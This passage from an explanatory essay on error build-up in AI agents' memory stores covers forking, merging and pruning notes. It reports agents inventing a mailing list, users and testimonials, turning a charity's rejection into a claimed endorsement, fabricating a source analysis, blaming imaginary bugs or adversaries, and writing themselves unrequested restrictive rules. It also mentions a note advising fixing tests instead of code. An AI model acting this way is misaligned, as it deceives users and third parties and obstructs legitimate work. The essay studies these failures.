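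At the highest rate, 75 populations died out in what the paper calls a mutational meltdown, half of them by generation 1,327. Another 12 stopped evolving. In each, a two-character change had independently turned the instruction for making mutations into a comment, so the models copied themselves perfectly. When Hintze made exact copies worthless, all 80 further populations died out.

The closest equivalent in an agent would be a fork that stops writing notes. It would gain no new errors, and it might win on a test that required no new knowledge, but its notes would go out of date as the project changed.

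### Selecting notes instead of forks

The letters in the game lineage could improve because the model varied them and left most of the genome unchanged. Agents could similarly keep or reject one note at a time. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) points out that overall success doesn't reveal what any single memory contributes. In its method, an agent finds an important decision in a finished task and writes a memory from it. The system then replays the decision with the memory in view and checks whether the memory moves the agent as intended, either towards an action that worked or away from one that failed.

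This test measures how much influence a note has, but not whether the note is true. The note in *The Memory Trap* about fixing the test rather than the code came from a task where that was the right fix, so it might well pass a replay of that task and still cause harm in the next task.

Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that any rule for admitting notes to a shared memory is a form of selection, even if nobody designed it as one. They compare four arrangements:

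| Who or what admits notes | What it favours | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews them | Whatever is easy to save | Truth, quality and origin |
| Automatic tests | Measurable performance | Judgement, honesty and diversity |
| Human principles, applied automatically | Notes that fit the principles | Anything the principles leave out |
| A person or governance process | Good judgement and coherence | Whatever the reviewer cannot evaluate |

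They don't rank these arrangements, and they warn that human review can be slow and biased. In Haigh's terms, rejecting a false note before it enters the store lowers U. In the worked example, rejecting half of the false notes would raise the number of error-free forks from 18 to 135 out of 1,000. A serial lineage would also carry 5 errors after 50 generations instead of 10.

The evidence comes from one group of agents, whose records in April 2026 included 12 events and 8 principles. Before the group introduced its review process, three false entries had accumulated in a memory file, each plausible enough to survive until an audit. Nobody counted all the entries from that period, so the error rate is unknown. Later, one version of the group's registry failed review and a corrected version passed. These records illustrate how such a process can work, but Cuadros and colleagues acknowledge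 that, without a comparison group, they cannot show that human review works better than automatic tests or no review.

Review did not prevent new errors either. After the process was in place, one agent fabricated an analysis of a source it had not read. The group recorded the failure and adopted a rule that agents should abstain rather than make something up.

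## What long-running agents have shown

If errors build up in memory stores, agents that have worked from their own notes for months should show signs of it. Several have run that long, but mostly in public projects not designed as experiments. The most systematic evidence comes from simulated conversations. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) planted facts in long series of conversations between a user and an assistant, then asked about them repeatedly as the series grew.

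Each series in the main tests lasted 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens. The user mentioned the facts in the first eight sessions. Later sessions added similar facts about other people, such as a cousin's library card number, and changed some of the user's own details. The researchers tested ten memory systems and scored the answers automatically against a key.

### Failures of writing, finding and using

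An agent may give a wrong answer because it never recorded the fact, because it can't find the note, or because it has the note in view and misreads it. To tell these failures apart, Zhu and colleagues asked the same question under three conditions:

1. The agent uses its own notes and its own search.
2. A perfect search returns every relevant note in the agent's store.
3. The agent receives the relevant passages of the original conversations instead of its notes.

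In the second and third conditions, the agent also sees competing facts, such as the cousin's card number, and has to work out which one answers the question. The gain in score from the first condition to the second measures failures of finding, and the gain from the second to the third measures failures of writing. Any errors left in the third are failures of use. If an agent scored 60%, 75% and 98%, for example, finding would account for 15 percentage points of the loss, writing for 23 and use for 2.

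A fork inherits its parent's notes, so it can still recover a detail that the parent recorded and then failed to find, but not one that the parent failed to record.

One question asked which bank works with the user's budgeting app. After 50 sessions, six of seven memory systems answered with the bank linked to another person's app. Perfect search was enough to correct the answer for three of them, while the other three needed the original conversation to answer correctly. One of these, Mem0, had kept the names of both apps but no note connecting the user's app to its bank.

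GPT-6 Luna, the model in these tests, rarely failed to use good evidence. It got at most 3% of answers wrong at session 50 when shown only the relevant passages. When the researchers mixed the same passages into the material each system would normally have shown it, the error rate ranged from 2% to 20%.

### Which memories declined

The table gives the share of correct answers about the planted facts at session 8 and session 50:

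| Memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire history in view | 93% → 8% | 100% → 94% | 97% → 97% |
| Search over the raw history | 95% → 58% | 99% → 62% | 98% → 69% |
| Notebook that the model edits | 48% → 19% | 90% → 87% | 97% → 92% |
| Latest session plus a short summary | 52% → 7% | 49% → 2% | 91% → 8% |

With the two newer models, the notebook hardly got worse, so rewriting notes for 50 sessions does not necessarily ruin them. The summary did badly with every model, probably because its word limit was only 2% of the length of the history it covered.

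The first two rows show that performance can collapse without any bad notes. Those agents had the complete, unedited history, but GPT-4o mini could not handle its length, and the search increasingly returned facts about other people. Neither decline is a ratchet, because a better model or search would reverse it.

Stores that keep everything also have trouble with details that change. With GPT-6 Luna, the system MemoryOS lost none of the planted facts, but it gave an outdated value for 85% of the details that had changed, compared with 6% for the notebook.

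Some losses were sudden. In session 4, one user mentioned their loyalty to a skincare brand. GPT-4o mini recorded the brand in its notebook as a shop, and by session 12 it was naming a neighbour's favourite cosmetics brand instead. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. At session 50, the agent confidently named a brand the user's old roommate liked. In a summary by GPT-6 Luna, the line about the brand moved towards the end as the text grew, until the program cut it to meet the word limit.

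Changing the model that maintains the store can do more damage than many sessions of ordinary use. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 maintained a summary for 30 sessions before the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 took over. By session 50, the summary had lost 64 percentage points more of its early facts than one that Haiku 4.5 maintained throughout. When GPT-6 Luna took over a notebook from GPT-4o mini, the change instead reduced the loss by 21 points. An operator who gives a forked copy of a store to a newer model therefore can't assume that it will preserve more of the contents.

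In all these tests, the researchers fixed the conversations in advance, so a wrong answer never affected what happened next. The study can show how facts disappear, but not whether an agent that acts on a false note will produce more false notes.

### The contact list that never existed

Agents in the AI Village act on their notes. In this public project, models from several companies pursue open-ended goals. Each model has its own computer and memory file, and they talk in a group chat. Kozobarich, an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the project grew from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight hours a day. AI Digest, the research initiative that runs the project, changes the goal every one to three weeks.

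According to AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026), an agent takes about 40 actions, adds to its memory and starts a new session with that memory in its prompt. The agent has to rewrite its memory only if it grows too long. Each agent therefore resembles a serial lineage, except that it also picks up claims from other agents.

In mid-2025, four agents were organising a public event in San Francisco when o3, an OpenAI model, invented a mailing list of 93 people. It told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, all four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although people in the chat repeatedly told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the project's help desk.

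The false notes may have lasted longer than the search. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a model-summarised timeline that may contain mistakes, shows the agents already referring to the list on day 63 of the project. On day 73, a staff member was still explaining that one agent had probably made it up and the rest had recorded it in their memories. The agents eventually accepted that the list had never existed.

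Kozobarich describes an incident, possibly the same one, in which the agents took such a correction as an attempt to deceive them. They trusted their logs, which showed that they had searched for a document and discussed it, but not that the document existed. The logs that Wang and colleagues worry about are similar because agents produced them while acting on a false note.

### A rejection that became an endorsement

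In a later project, the Village's agents built a tool to help people check whether they qualified for benefits, and emailed charities about it. Only Heifer International replied, and it declined twice. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that the charity had declined but had also validated the tool, which counted as "social proof". The claim grew over dozens of emails, until Claude Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

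Opus had received one of the rejections itself and had understood it. Every prompt included its whole memory, which contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim, so Opus had the information it needed but failed to use it.

The exaggeration about Heifer might have happened even without Sonnet's false note. When the same agents promoted a puzzle game to journalists, no agent had supplied a misleading claim at the start, but most of them began inventing users and testimonials after five to ten emails. In response, AI Digest told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email, which kept further false claims from reaching charities but did not remove any from memory.

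Tekofsky also noticed that o3 often invented placeholder data when it couldn't find real data, and later treated the placeholders as real. It probably made this mistake because it dropped the word "placeholder" when it condensed its memory.

### A false belief that kept returning

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had run in the Village for more than 1,427 hours by mid-2026. During that time, people or other agents corrected its explanation for its own failures at least three times:

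| When | What the agent believed | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Day 100, July 2025 | Bugs were stopping it from running its online T-shirt shop | Staff found that it was clicking the wrong things |
| Day 252, December 2025 | The platform suffered from a long list of named faults | The project's director explained that most were user error |
| Day 447, June 2026 | A hostile adversary was blocking its network access | Other agents persuaded it to test the connection |

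The first case comes from *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, which the agent narrates and a human editor corrects. In one note, the editor points out that Gemini had set up an earlier shop, which it left out of its account of the rush to list a shirt.

In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Kozobarich and Horwitz quote the memory of a Gemini agent, where it described its catalogue of faults as "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". The correction was in its memory, but about six months later the agent was documenting attacks on its computer.

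In June 2026, AI Digest asked the other agents to help Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), another model-written timeline from AI Digest, they urged Gemini to try a simple download command and a simulated software installation before changing its firewall. Both worked, and Gemini retracted its theory. It had apparently gone weeks without running a test that could have proved it wrong, like the tower-building agent that had stopped trying to place blocks.

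AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the correction was still in the agent's memory a week later. Gemini resumed work on the project's goals but was no better at them, and it again blamed bugs for its misclicks. The agent was more self-critical in a later memory extract in AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, attributing four failed code submissions to its initial overconfidence.

The deleted error may have returned because the model tends to blame its surroundings, rather than because it grew back from surviving notes. Gemini 3 Pro, which had a separate memory, also reported bugs that human testers couldn't reproduce. It eventually accepted the evidence, but Kozobarich and Horwitz found that its memory then recorded that Gemini 3 had disproved the bugs and left out the staff member who had intervened. They also saw Claude agents pick up the Geminis' belief that the platform was broken and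 stop attempting tasks. Kozobarich and Horwitz present these as enthusiasts' observations, not as rigorous research.

Agents sometimes failed to follow correct rules stored in their own memory. Claude Opus 4.7 had stored a rule to check for its own earlier messages before sending feedback, but didn't follow it and sent the same feedback twice. It concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 then wrote a script that blocks duplicate messages, so the check no longer depended on the agent remembering it.

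### Thirty hours on an island

*Is this machine playing?*, the study with the tower-building agent, has fewer confounds because nobody intervened and each agent was alone. Thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours on a simulated island with no assigned task. Their context and the island reset every hour, but their memory files carried over.

One agent had recorded as fact that it could not place a large rock. No one told it that the note was wrong, but it later tried again from a higher position and succeeded. In the same stretch of play, it discovered that throwing the rock hard produced extra building blocks.

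The files grew steadily, and the agents rarely deleted anything. Even so, when the researchers later set four tasks, such as building the tallest tower, the experienced agents generally outperformed agents new to the island. Removing notes about a technique made agents worse at the task that needed it, so at least some of the advantage came from the notes.

These runs accumulated false notes and still did better overall, but the conditions were favourable. The island returned to the same state every hour, so notes about it could not go out of date, and an agent could test most beliefs in seconds without penalty. An agent with a false note about a customer's contract cannot test it this way.

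### Reports from developers

The anecdote that most resembles a ratchet comes from spacebrr, a company that sells teams of software agents. In *the agents were writing their own rules. we didn't ask them to* (2026), the company describes a set of instructions that every agent reads at startup and can edit. Over 30 days, agents made dozens of additions, all of them restrictions. One, added after a bad change, prohibited modifying the automated build and test system without a formal decision. Each rule looked reasonable alone, and because every agent started fresh, none saw the pattern until one read the edit history.

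The company labelled each instruction to show whether the founder or an agent had written it, and protected the most important ones, but did not require approval for every edit. It blames the build-up of restrictions on training that rewards caution, but reports no test of that explanation and no measurement of whether the agents' work got worse. Some of the rules may have been useful. The account is also inconsistent, since it says that no edit removed a restriction but describes a concern about agents removing the founder's restrictions. The edit history made every change reversible, so the one-way trend could be undone.

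Other developers have found false notes by inspecting their agents' memory stores. In *Sonnet hallucinated. My agent stored it as fact*, חן describes shutting down an agent that seemed to have been hacked. Four days later, its database showed that the agent had stored a model's confident but false claim that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was folklore, not a real model. In *My system denied having memories even though they were*, the error came from a separate logging program, which recorded a refusal that never happened. The system treated the record as its own memory and added details. The developer corrected the error the same day.

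### What can hide or mimic accumulation

These cases are known only because someone noticed them, and people are more likely to notice an adversary than a missing exception to a rule. The cases show that a false note can last for days or weeks in real use. But nobody counted how many notes the agents wrote or how many were false, so the cases can't give us the rates of new errors and corrections that determine whether the number of errors keeps rising.

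Human help makes it even harder to estimate those rates. Staff corrected Gemini twice and arranged the third correction, so we can't tell from its record what would have happened without their help. Frequent corrections could keep a store fairly free of errors even if the agent would never have repaired it on its own.

An agent can appear to recover from memory errors when its tasks change. A false note about an event's mailing list, for example, does no harm once the event is over, even if the note stays in the file. A harder goal can make an agent's memory seem to have deteriorated when it has not.

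Model changes make error accumulation harder to measure because they can either hide damage to an agent's memory or cause it. In May 2025, AI Digest replaced GPT-4.1 with o4-mini, then replaced that with Claude Opus 4 three days later. A stronger model may do better work from worse notes, so a team's results can improve while its errors build up. Zhu and colleagues also found that a new model can quickly discard facts its predecessor had kept.

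The Village also had no matching agents without memory, so the causes of the Heifer emails and Gemini's suspicions remain unclear. Forking makes a suitable comparison fairly easy. An operator could give one copy of a model today's memory store, another last month's and a third an empty one, then set all three the same tasks several times. If last month's store reliably produced better work on tasks where neither set of notes was out of date, the notes themselves would have deteriorated.

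## Recombining memories from separate forks

An operator with several forks can combine notes from two or more of them into a new store. This is equivalent to recombination, Muller's remedy for the ratchet. It can undo a click of the ratchet as long as every note has a correct version in at least one fork, much as mating helped the descendants of the cloned mice recover.

### A worked example with 100 notes

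Suppose an operator forks a store of 100 correct notes, and a month later each of the two forks has five false notes. If the ten errors are in ten different notes, every note is still correct in at least one fork. But copying either fork would pass on its five errors.

The operator now builds a child by taking each note at random from one fork or the other. The 90 notes that are correct in both forks stay correct. For each of the other ten, the child has an even chance of getting the correct version, so the chance that all ten are right is 2^−10, or 1 in 1,024. The average child has five errors, the same as each parent, but about 38% of children have fewer and another 38% have more.

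Random mixing therefore requires many children and a way to select among them. An operator who made ten children and could tell which had the fewest errors would have an 85% chance of getting one with three or fewer. For a 95% chance of getting one with no errors, the operator would need about 3,000 children.

Because the notes are text, the operator can compare the two stores note by note and find all ten disagreements, which leaves 10 notes to check instead of 100. But a disagreement doesn't show which version is right. If the operator picks the right version with probability p, the merged store has 10 × (1 − p) errors on average. Guessing leaves five errors, the same as random mixing, while a check that is right 90% of the time leaves one.

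If a third fork had its five errors in still other notes, no check would be needed. Each note would be correct in at least two of the three forks, so a majority vote would always find the correct version.

Standard merging software can do worse than guessing. Git, the version-control program that most software projects use, compares both branches with their last common version. If only one branch has changed a passage, Git keeps the change. In the example, each error arose when one fork changed a correct note that the other left alone. If each note had its own file, Git would accept all ten errors without reporting a conflict. A rule that always kept the unchanged version would remove the ten errors, but also every useful update that only one fork had made.

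### Errors that both forks share

If the original store had three false notes when the operator forked it, both forks inherited them. Comparing the forks doesn't flag those notes because the forks agree on them, and no mixture of the two stores can correct them. Baake and Gabriel make the same exception for mutations that a whole population carries. Correcting a shared error requires a source outside the two forks, such as the code, the user or a copy from before the error.

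An operator should therefore compare sibling stores before discarding any, because all later forks will share the errors of the one that survives.

Forks that run the same model may share new errors too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested questions that require rough numerical estimates and found that the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. The paper estimated that 30 answers from one model were equivalent to only about 1.1 independent answers.

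Using different models gives limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models that shared a company or architecture, and between more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

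In these tests, every model answered the same questions. Forks that do different work see different evidence, so their notes may have fewer errors in common. But any shared errors reduce what a comparison can find. If two forks each had five errors and shared two of them, only six notes would disagree, and even a perfect check of those six would leave the two shared errors in the merged store.

### Notes that depend on each other

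*Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* points out that recombination can destroy good combinations of genes as well as create them. Recombining memories can likewise separate notes that depend on each other. Suppose one fork moves a database and updates two notes, one with the new address and one with a backup command that works there. A child that takes the new address from this fork and the old backup command from its sibling may not have a working backup, even though both parents did.

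A comparison would flag both notes, but an operator who settled them separately could still end up with the broken pair. To avoid this, the operator would have to know which notes are linked and keep them together.

### Inheritance as random sampling

Giorgio Gilestro, a life sciences researcher at Imperial College London, made the fullest attempt to apply this part of biology to AI in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, published in September 2026. The paper studies probability distributions, model weights and adapters, not written notes. Its model reproduces the permanent losses of Muller's ratchet without including the mutations that cause them. Knowledge disappears because a child fails to sample it, whereas in Haigh's model new errors damage it.

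The basic model represents knowledge as a list of 1,000 items, such as facts or abilities, each with a frequency. To make a child, the model draws n random samples from the parent's distribution, and the item frequencies in those samples become the child's knowledge. If n is 200, a child can inherit at most 200 of the 1,000 items, and the rare ones are the most likely to be missing. Unless other data are added, an item that a child doesn't inherit is also lost to its descendants.

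Gilestro measures diversity as the chance that two random samples are different items. Without outside data, expected diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation. With n = 200, it falls by 0.5% per generation, or about 39% over 100 generations.

Real networks that generated sequences lost items more slowly than this model predicts, because they gave some probability to items they had never seen. A network that generated images favoured common items and lost rare ones faster than predicted. Gilestro trained it on 30 kinds of handwritten digit, then trained each successor only on its predecessor's images. Only one kind was left within 15 generations. When about 10% of the training images in each generation were real, all 30 survived.

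For memory stores, the closest parallel is consolidation, which can drop rare details in the same way.

### Fresh data as immigration

Real data play the role of immigrants from a population that still has the lost variants. If m real samples join the n inherited ones in each generation, diversity settles at this share of the diversity in the real data:

m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²)

When m is small beside n, this is approximately 2m / (2m + 1), and n drops out. What matters is the number of real samples, not their share of the training set:

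| Real samples per generation | Diversity kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 91% |
| 10 | 95% |
| 50 | 99% |

Following two samples back through the generations shows why. In each generation, the chance that both came from the same parent sample is about 1 in n, and the chance that one of them was a fresh real sample is about 2m in n. If they reach a shared parent first, they are identical. If one reaches a real sample first, they are as likely to differ as two draws from the real data. Reaching a real sample first is 2m times as likely as reaching a shared parent first, whatever n is, because a larger training set dilutes the real samples and slows the random loss by the same factor.

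Overall diversity is a poor guide to whether any one rare item survives. An item with frequency p appears at least once among m real samples with probability 1 − e^(−mp). If it makes up one in 10,000 real samples, each generation needs 10,000 of them to have even a 63% chance of including it. Drawing the real samples from the right topic helps. When Gilestro divided the items into ten topics and drew all the real samples from one, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when the same number of samples covered all ten.

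For an agent's memory, this suggests making a fixed number of outside checks per generation and using them on notes that are rare and important, such as a prohibition the user mentioned once. But the rule that only the count matters, and not the share, depends on fresh samples arriving in every generation and each child replacing its parent. Chen and colleagues' store kept every old record, and one true record among 160 was almost useless there, so the share did matter.

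In the model, once a population adopts its own collapsed output as its reference, it never recovers the items it has lost, whatever real data it receives afterwards. An operator might risk something similar by deleting the original records and then accepting new notes only if they agree with the existing ones.

In a related simulation, Gilestro let 60 agents evolve for 80 generations. When their scores depended only on how well they agreed with one another, they all settled on the same poor solution. Gilestro acknowledges that this result is built into the scoring rule.

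### Merging and averaging

One of the two ways to combine several parents is to train a child on the average of their outputs. Gilestro compares this to blending inheritance, the nineteenth-century idea that offspring are a mixture of their parents. In 1867, the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected that blending would halve a rare, useful trait at every cross until it disappeared.

Averaging has the same effect on rare knowledge. If only one of four parents has an item, the average gives it a quarter of its original weight. Adding parents makes it more likely that at least one has the item, but dilutes the item by the same factor, so a rare item's chance of survival doesn't change.

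The other way is to keep each item at the strength it has in the parent that holds it most strongly. Every additional parent then improves the odds, but something has to identify the best parent for each item. The gain also depends on how alike the parents are. If each of N parents has an item with probability q, and ρ is the correlation between them, the chance that at least one has it is

ρq + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − q)^N)

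If four parents each have a 50% chance of keeping a detail, the chance that at least one keeps it is 94% when their losses are independent, but only 54% when the correlation between their losses (ρ) is 0.9. If forks of one model tend to lose the same details, keeping more forks adds little.

Gilestro tested both ideas on language models. Each specialist was a copy of the same base model with an adapter trained on one kind of task. On easy tasks, merging the adapters of three specialists, with adjustments where they conflicted, produced a model better than any of the three. With a small base model, the merged model scored 65%, compared with 59% for the best specialist. On harder tasks with a larger model, averaging the adapters produced a model that scored 41%, no better than the best specialist. Keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one scored 50%.

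When memories are stored as text, an operator can avoid dilution by copying both forks' notes word for word. Something like blending can still occur when a model rewrites two specific notes as one vague note.

### Six generations of merging

In Gilestro's six-generation experiment, the three lineages learned the same six skills in different orders and reviewed examples of earlier skills as they went. The versions of the experiment differed in when lineages merged and with whom:

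| Merging policy | Final accuracy over six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 79.6% |
| Merge early on, then stop | 79.3% |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 79.2% |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations back | 66% |
| Always merge with another current lineage | 27% |

Merging helped at first, when each partner had skills that the other lacked. The lineages that could decline a merge started at 68%, compared with 60% for those that never merged, but this advantage disappeared by the end. Every lineage eventually learned all six skills, so merging could speed up learning but not raise the final level.

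Forced merging between current lineages caused a collapse starting in the fourth generation. Its timing followed the number of generations, though the experiments could not separate the age of the adapters from the number of skills they held. Gilestro had first suspected that lineages were learning incompatible ways of answering, such as "yes/no" in one task and "1/2" in another, but moving those tasks to the beginning or end of the curriculum did not change when the collapse began.

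Merging with an ancestor was much safer than merging with another current lineage in all three repeats. An ancestor lacks the lineage's latest skills, but it has learned nothing in a conflicting way. However, lineages that merged with their ancestors finished about 14 points below those that never merged, so the result doesn't show that such merges improve a lineage. An agent might still benefit from merging with an earlier saved copy of its memory, because the copy predates the latest errors. The copy would also lack the latest lessons, and it couldn't correct errors made before it was saved.

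### Lineages that can no longer merge

Biological populations that have been separated long enough may no longer produce healthy offspring together. Gilestro looked for an equivalent in models by training pairs of networks from the same starting point.

Separate training alone did not make models incompatible. In one test, two image classifiers each learned classes that the other lacked, for up to 6.4 times as long as their original training. Each had forgotten the other's classes and scored about 50% alone, but the merged model scored 95.5%. Language models also merged better when they had trained for longer on separate tasks.

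Conflicting conventions did cause merges to fail. When Gilestro gave two image classifiers different labels for the same pictures, the merged network's accuracy fell from 97% to 3% as the share of conflicting labels rose. In a language-model test, two specialist models learned opposite ways to respond to "sort this list". Each specialist scored 23% to 25% on these questions, and the merged models scored 2%, 12% and 16% across three repeats.

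Disagreement between the two parent models was the best predictor of a failed merge. Across 39 pairs, the more often the parents answered the same questions differently, the more accuracy the merged model tended to lose, with a rank correlation of 0.45. The distance between the parents' weights did not detectably predict this loss.

An operator could try the same test on two forks before combining their notes. Text has an advantage because a store can hold two conflicting conventions if each note includes the condition for using it. For example, one fork might record that the finance team's reports sort dates from oldest to newest, and another that the web page sorts them from newest to oldest. If earlier rewrites have removed those conditions, the notes contradict each other, and a merge that keeps only one makes the loss permanent.

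### Tests of pooled text memory

Several studies from 2026 combine written lessons from different agents. They measure task success, not the number of false notes, and none follows a population of forks through many rounds of separation and merging.

*EvoSkill-S1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to recombining forks. The researchers started from one bank of written advice for mathematics and programming problems and developed five versions separately, using a model to rewrite the advice by a different method in each. One method, crossover, kept the main procedure from one note and added a compatible improvement from another, which lowers the risk of separating steps that belong together. The researchers then selected notes from all five banks to make a combined bank no larger than the limit for a single one.

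With a 4-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, the combined bank beat the average of the five separate banks on all seven benchmarks, at both bank sizes tested. The gains ranged from 0.2 to 2.1 percentage points. Because the comparison is with the average, an operator who could identify the best separate bank might do as well by keeping it.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, tested whether agents that serve different users benefit from one another's experience. In the main test, each agent worked on websites that only other agents had used before. With shared notes, the share of correct steps rose by 2.4 to 4.1 points across four models. The benefit shrank when an agent had relevant experience of its own:

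| Tasks whose website the agent's own notes covered | Gain from sharing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.1 points |
| 50% | 1.3 points |
| 99% | −0.1 points |

Forks of one store should likewise gain little from merging soon after they separate, because they still have almost the same notes.

Sharing also spread poor lessons. When the researchers replaced human demonstrations with the agents' own attempts, agents with shared notes lost 5.9 points, compared with 1.5 for agents that used only their own notes. The 4.4-point difference is about as large as the original gain from sharing. Hu and colleagues caution that the shared notes were usually about the website in question, while an agent's own notes never were, so errors in the shared notes had more opportunity to affect performance.

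In a coding test, agents scored 69.3 with a shared store that a model could revise and 65.7 with one that only added notes. The revised stores ended with 1 to 40 notes, and the add-only stores with more than 460. In the puzzle experiment, by contrast, GPT-5.4 did best when it added notes without seeing the old ones. One possible explanation for the difference is that Hu and colleagues' agents could retrieve only five notes at a time, and near-duplicates may have taken the place of useful ones.

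Merging too many lessons at once loses detail. In *Combee*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had a model combine lessons from parallel attempts at financial calculations. When it processed one lesson at a time, the final store had 264 entries and accuracy was 87.0%. When it processed 100 together, only 21 entries remained and accuracy fell to 72.5%. All 100 lessons fitted into the context window, but the model kept general reminders and dropped specific rules, such as how to round.

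They solve this by merging lessons in small groups and then merging the results, including each lesson twice in case one group drops it. On AppWorld, with lessons from 40 attempts at a time, this scored 65.8%, compared with 55.7% for a single merge and 53.3% for no memory. Small groups would probably work better for merging dozens of forks too.

Combining memories from different models may also help more than combining memories from copies of one model. *MemCollab* (2026) reports that memory drawn from several models' attempts outperformed memory drawn from a single agent's attempts. That would fit the evidence that copies of one model share many errors.

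### Repair with help from a sibling

Only one of these experiments directly tests whether a healthy relative helps repair a planted fault, and it concerns the agents' program code. In Weng, Antoniades and colleagues' *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), coding agents repeatedly modify the software that runs them. Two agents share their past changes, logs and results before each makes its next version.

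The researchers planted a bug in one agent and paired it with a bug-free agent from the same parent group. Over five trials, the faulty agent repaired itself in 1.4 rounds on average, while agents that evolved alone needed 5. The sharing system also solved 71.0% of the tasks on a standard programming benchmark, compared with 56.7% for isolated lineages after the same number of agents.

Part of the advantage came from combining discoveries. The researchers identified nine tools that had driven the improvements. The best agent in the sharing system had eight of them, while the best isolated agent had five, because the others had appeared in branches it could not draw on. This is the benefit that recombination should provide. The repair result may not carry over to notes, however, because a bug in an agent's software lowers its test results at once, while a false note can sit unused for months.

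### Finding and settling contradictions

A merge can correct errors only if whoever does it sees both versions. In *GitOfThoughts*, Shekar, H S and Krishnan (2026) stored two agents' lessons in git and planted five contradictions between them. Git reported all five as conflicts when each topic had its own file. When the file names depended on the contents, contradictory notes got different names, so git combined them without reporting a conflict. Joining the two sets of notes end to end also kept all five contradictions without warning. The test used placeholder lessons, and the researchers have not yet measured whether merged memory makes an agent more accurate.

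Summaries can hide contradictions even earlier. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 conflicting figures in collections of business documents. Either one agent read the documents and wrote a report, or several workers read them and reported to a lead agent. The workers together found both versions of a figure 68.7% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the single agent. But the lead's reports identified only 13.2% of the conflicts, compared with 16.2% for the single agent.

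Most of the evidence was lost between the workers and the lead. When the workers had found both versions of a figure, their reports included both only 35% of the time. Conflicts were hardest to detect when one worker had read one version and another worker the other. A worker who has seen only one version has no reason to think the figure is in dispute and may leave it out. Sibling forks are in the same position, so an operator should compare their full stores rather than summaries of them.

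Once a contradiction is visible, someone still has to settle it. *MELD* (Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for merging agents' memories that preserves contradictions for later review and deliberately doesn't decide which side is true. Letting a model resolve the differences has had mixed results. In a small test, *LatticeMind* (2026) replayed two real histories of code changes with plausible but wrong notes added. Merging by a model scored 0.61, merging in increments 0.41 and joining everything end to end 0.18.

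*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) tested whether agents answer more accurately when their memory shows contradictions. On 282 questions about conflicting facts, an agent's accuracy was 97.5% whether its memory showed both versions or only the latest, because the latest was usually right. When agents declined to answer if the conflict was close, accuracy dropped to 64.9%, and they still gave confident wrong answers to 2.1% of the questions.

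Keeping both versions of a contradictory claim made a difference when agents could check the claim before acting. In a simulated test, agents whose memory kept both versions succeeded every time after checking. Those whose memory had already discarded one version succeeded 60% of the time and acted confidently on a false claim in the other 40%. Knowing about the contradiction helped because the agent then knew what to check.

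Merging can also restore a false note that one fork has deleted, if a sibling fork still has it and the merge keeps every note from both. To prevent this, StateFuse records the deletion as a separate entry that travels with the store. The entry can refer to the claim itself, not just one copy of it, so it also suppresses copies that arrive later from other forks. This protects against an error inherited from a shared ancestor as soon as any fork has found it, provided the fork was right to delete the note.

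## Pruning, raw records and restored checkpoints

A serial lineage has no siblings to merge with, so any repair has to come from its own notes, records and earlier versions. The simplest repair is pruning, which deletes some notes and leaves the rest unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that it helps. When GPT-5.4 could add notes but not edit them, letting it delete notes as well raised its final puzzle score in all four variants, by 4 to 14 points. They also removed one note by hand from a set of WebShop notes. It had led the agent to page through search results instead of buying anything, and the agent succeeded more often after the note was removed.

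The researchers had read that note and knew what it did. An automatic rule has to choose what to delete on weaker evidence.

### Deleting by age, use, score or contradiction

Age-based rules delete notes after a set time or make them gradually harder to retrieve. Use-based rules delete notes the agent rarely retrieves, while score-based rules delete notes it retrieves for tasks that go badly. A contradiction rule deletes one of two conflicting notes, usually the older. *FSFM* (2026), a framework for forgetting in agents, adds a category for deletions triggered by safety concerns.

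Xiong and colleagues tested deleting records by use and by score on their three agents, which store past solutions as examples. Their use rule deletes a record if the agent has retrieved it no more than a set number of times in the latest period, which limits the size of the store. For example, the health-records agent retrieves four records per task, or 400 over 100 tasks, so a rule that requires at least two retrievals in that period can keep at most 200 of the older records.

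Their score rule waits until the agent has retrieved a record more than a minimum number of times. It then deletes the record if the average score on those tasks is at or below a threshold. The scores came either from a check against the right answer or from a language model, and the same grader also decided which solutions entered the store:

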